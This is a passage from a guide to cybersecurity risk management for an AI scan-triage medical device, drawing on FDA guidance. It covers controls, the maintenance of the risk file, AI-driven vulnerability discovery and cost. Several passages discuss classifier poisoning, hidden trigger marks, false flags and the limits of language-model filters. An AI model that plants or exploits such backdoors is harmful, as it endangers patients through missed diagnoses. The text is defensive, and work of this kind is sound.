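FDA describes resilience as a safety margin against unknown future vulnerabilities. Several kinds of control can provide this margin because they limit what goes wrong, whatever the cause.

The cheapest risk control is often to limit what a model can do. Chase and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The scan-triage language model only needs to write drafts, so it shouldn't be able to sign them, email them or search the archive. The classifier should be able to move urgent scans up the list but not remove any.

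Other scans can still move ahead of one that is waiting, so the software could also send any scan to the top after 45 minutes. This works well if an attacker falsely flags scans that arrive later. But if 30 scans arrive together, a radiologist who reads ten an hour will need three hours to read them all, whatever the order, so the hospital would need a second radiologist on call.

*Human confirmation* is less dependable than it sounds. A radiologist can catch a wrong draft by looking at the images, but the experiment with tampered lung scans suggests that radiologists will often miss the error if someone has removed the bleed from the scan. Even with genuine images, a tired radiologist may rely on a reassuring draft. FDA recommends that manufacturers consider usability tests for tasks that transfer risk to users. The scan-triage manufacturer could mix wrong drafts into a simulated night shift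 and count how many the radiologists sign. To reduce reliance on the drafts, it could also hide each one until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

*Input checks* can reject scans that come from an unknown sender, have impossible dimensions or belong to a patient who isn't in the hospital. FDA points out that a cryptographic check can show that nobody changed the data in transit, but not that the data is valid. A scan from a compromised scanner could therefore pass. Filters on a language model's inputs and outputs are even less certain. Chase and colleagues warn that such filters can't guarantee full control over what the model does.

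Logging can reveal an entry missing from the risk file, though it doesn't stop an attack. For each scan, the software could store a digital fingerprint from the scanner, another from the image the classifier received, the classifier's version and score, the draft, and the radiologist's corrections. FDA recommends storing logs securely outside the device, where an intruder on the device would find them harder to alter.

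A *fallback mode* keeps the hospital working when part of the product fails. If the cloud or the classifier stops, radiologists could read scans in order of arrival, with a clear warning on the screen. An attacker may be able to trigger the fallback, as the testers did with the recovery script, so the manufacturer needs to test it as thoroughly as normal operation. FDA advises against letting devices return to older software versions unless safety absolutely requires it.

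*Fast updates* shorten the time during which an attack works. FDA suggests keeping security patches separate from the regular feature cycle, and preserving the tools used to build and test the original product. It recommends measuring the share of known vulnerabilities patched, the time to produce a patch, and the time until every device has it. The last measure is the most relevant to patients, because a patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

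These controls compensate well for threats missing from the file if they lead to a known hazard, but much less for a missing hazard. An insulin pump's dose limit helps against any attack that would exceed it, but not against an allergic reaction to the pump. For the scan-triage product, the limit on waiting time helps with hidden triggers, false flags and many other causes of delay, but it doesn't stop someone from learning whose scans are in the training data. A manufacturer should therefore worry more about missing a hazard than about missing a variant of a known attack.

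### When to reopen the file

The argument holds only while its assumptions are true. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains that many safety cases leave assumptions unstated, so working out what a change affects becomes "detective work". If the scan-triage file links each assumption to the entries that rely on it, an engineer can find those entries in minutes.

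| Trigger | Who watches for it | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained classifier, every quarter | Model trainer | Poisoning entries, score range, tests of the check on drafts |
| A supplier changes the pretrained model or the language model | Purchasing manager, through a contract that requires notice | Every entry and test that relies on that model |
| A new catalogue version | Security engineer, monthly | New and changed techniques, and related exclusions |
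| A security advisory about a component | Security engineer, daily | Entries for every product version that contains the component |
| An incident, a complaint or an unusual number of blocked drafts | Complaints manager | The affected entry, its rating and similar entries |
| A new feature, or a hospital that uses the product differently | Product manager | The system description and all exclusions |
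| The end of support | Regulatory manager | Updates, stored patient data and the handover of risks to hospitals |

In a small company, two people might do all of this, but each task still needs a named owner and a deputy to cover holidays. FDA recommends that the cybersecurity management plan list the people responsible, the sources they monitor and how often.

Keeping up with new catalogue entries takes less work than it appears to. ATLAS grew by 35 techniques in eight months, or between four and five a month. If the product has four parts and checking one technique against one part takes five minutes, the new entries would take about an hour and a half each month.

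Retraining is easier to overlook. FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that doesn't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. FDA recommends less documentation for such changes when they need a new application. A classifier retrained on poisoned scans could fit that description, so the manufacturer shouldn't use FDA's example to decide whether to reopen the risk file.

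Hospitals will also be running different versions. If half have installed the July classifier and the rest still have the April one, a single residual risk rating may be wrong for some of them. FDA recommends assessing each vulnerability for every version still in use.

Suppose a hospital reports a missed bleed. The complaints manager asks for the two image fingerprints, which don't match, so someone or something changed the scan after it left the scanner. An engineer traces the change to a remote-support tool that the risk file excluded because "hospitals don't allow remote access to this server".

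The manufacturer warns its other customers and blocks the route. It adds the threat to the file and looks for other exclusions made for the same reason. It also asks why its earlier search missed the tool. If the network engineer who reviewed the product had worked only at hospitals that ban remote access, the next review should include someone from a hospital that allows it.

### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

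AI has made it much cheaper to search software for flaws. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in open-source software. The systems patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

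A manufacturer should therefore give little weight to the absence of known flaws in an old component. It should also reconsider any exploitability rating that is low only because an attack would take rare skill or months of work. If the scan-triage manufacturer rated a flaw in its image library "low" for that reason, "high" now seems a safer starting point unless something else hinders the attacker, such as needing physical access to the scanner.

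FDA gives annual testing as an example of a regular interval. If flaws become discoverable at random times, an annual search finds them six months later on average, while a monthly search finds them about two weeks later. Since manufacturers can use the same kind of tools as attackers, an automated search every month and before every release seems reasonable, with a deeper test by people once a year. Checking the findings and getting hospitals to install the patches may then be the difficult part.

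This affects ordinary code much more than a model's learned behaviour. A tool that reads the scan-triage software might find the flaw in the recovery script, but not a trigger mark hidden in the classifier's parameters. The ratings for poisoning should still depend mainly on who can get scans into the retraining pool.

Advisories about cryptography also belong on the watch list. Chase and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break signature methods now in common use and let attackers falsify software updates. Attackers could then use a fast update system to reach every hospital it serves.

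### Cost, and where a small manufacturer should start

For the scan-triage product, the first search might take about 34 person-days. STRIDE takes 14 hours and STPA perhaps 16, and both need four people, which makes 120 person-hours. ATLAS takes 34 person-hours, Huwyler's taxonomy about 18, the four expert lists 16, and ten days of testing 80. The total is 268 person-hours, not counting time to write up the results or build any controls, which could easily take longer than the search.

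A company that can't afford all of this should start by listing the hazards and checking that each has at least one control that works whatever the cause. Next, it should draw a diagram of the system, including training, recovery and support, and pay two or three outsiders for half a day each to say what is missing. Someone needs to start watching for advisories before the first sale. The full pass through a catalogue can come after that, and a language model can do much of the first draft.

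The company can adopt specialist notation for assurance cases later or not at all. FDA doesn't prescribe a format for infusion pump assurance cases, and a few pages of claims, evidence and doubts would be enough to start with.

It can also reduce the product's scope. If the first release of the scan-triage product didn't retrain on scans from customer hospitals, those hospitals would have no way to poison the classifier, and the manufacturer wouldn't need to reopen the file every quarter for retraining. The classifier would improve more slowly, but that is probably a good trade for a company with two engineers and no security specialist.
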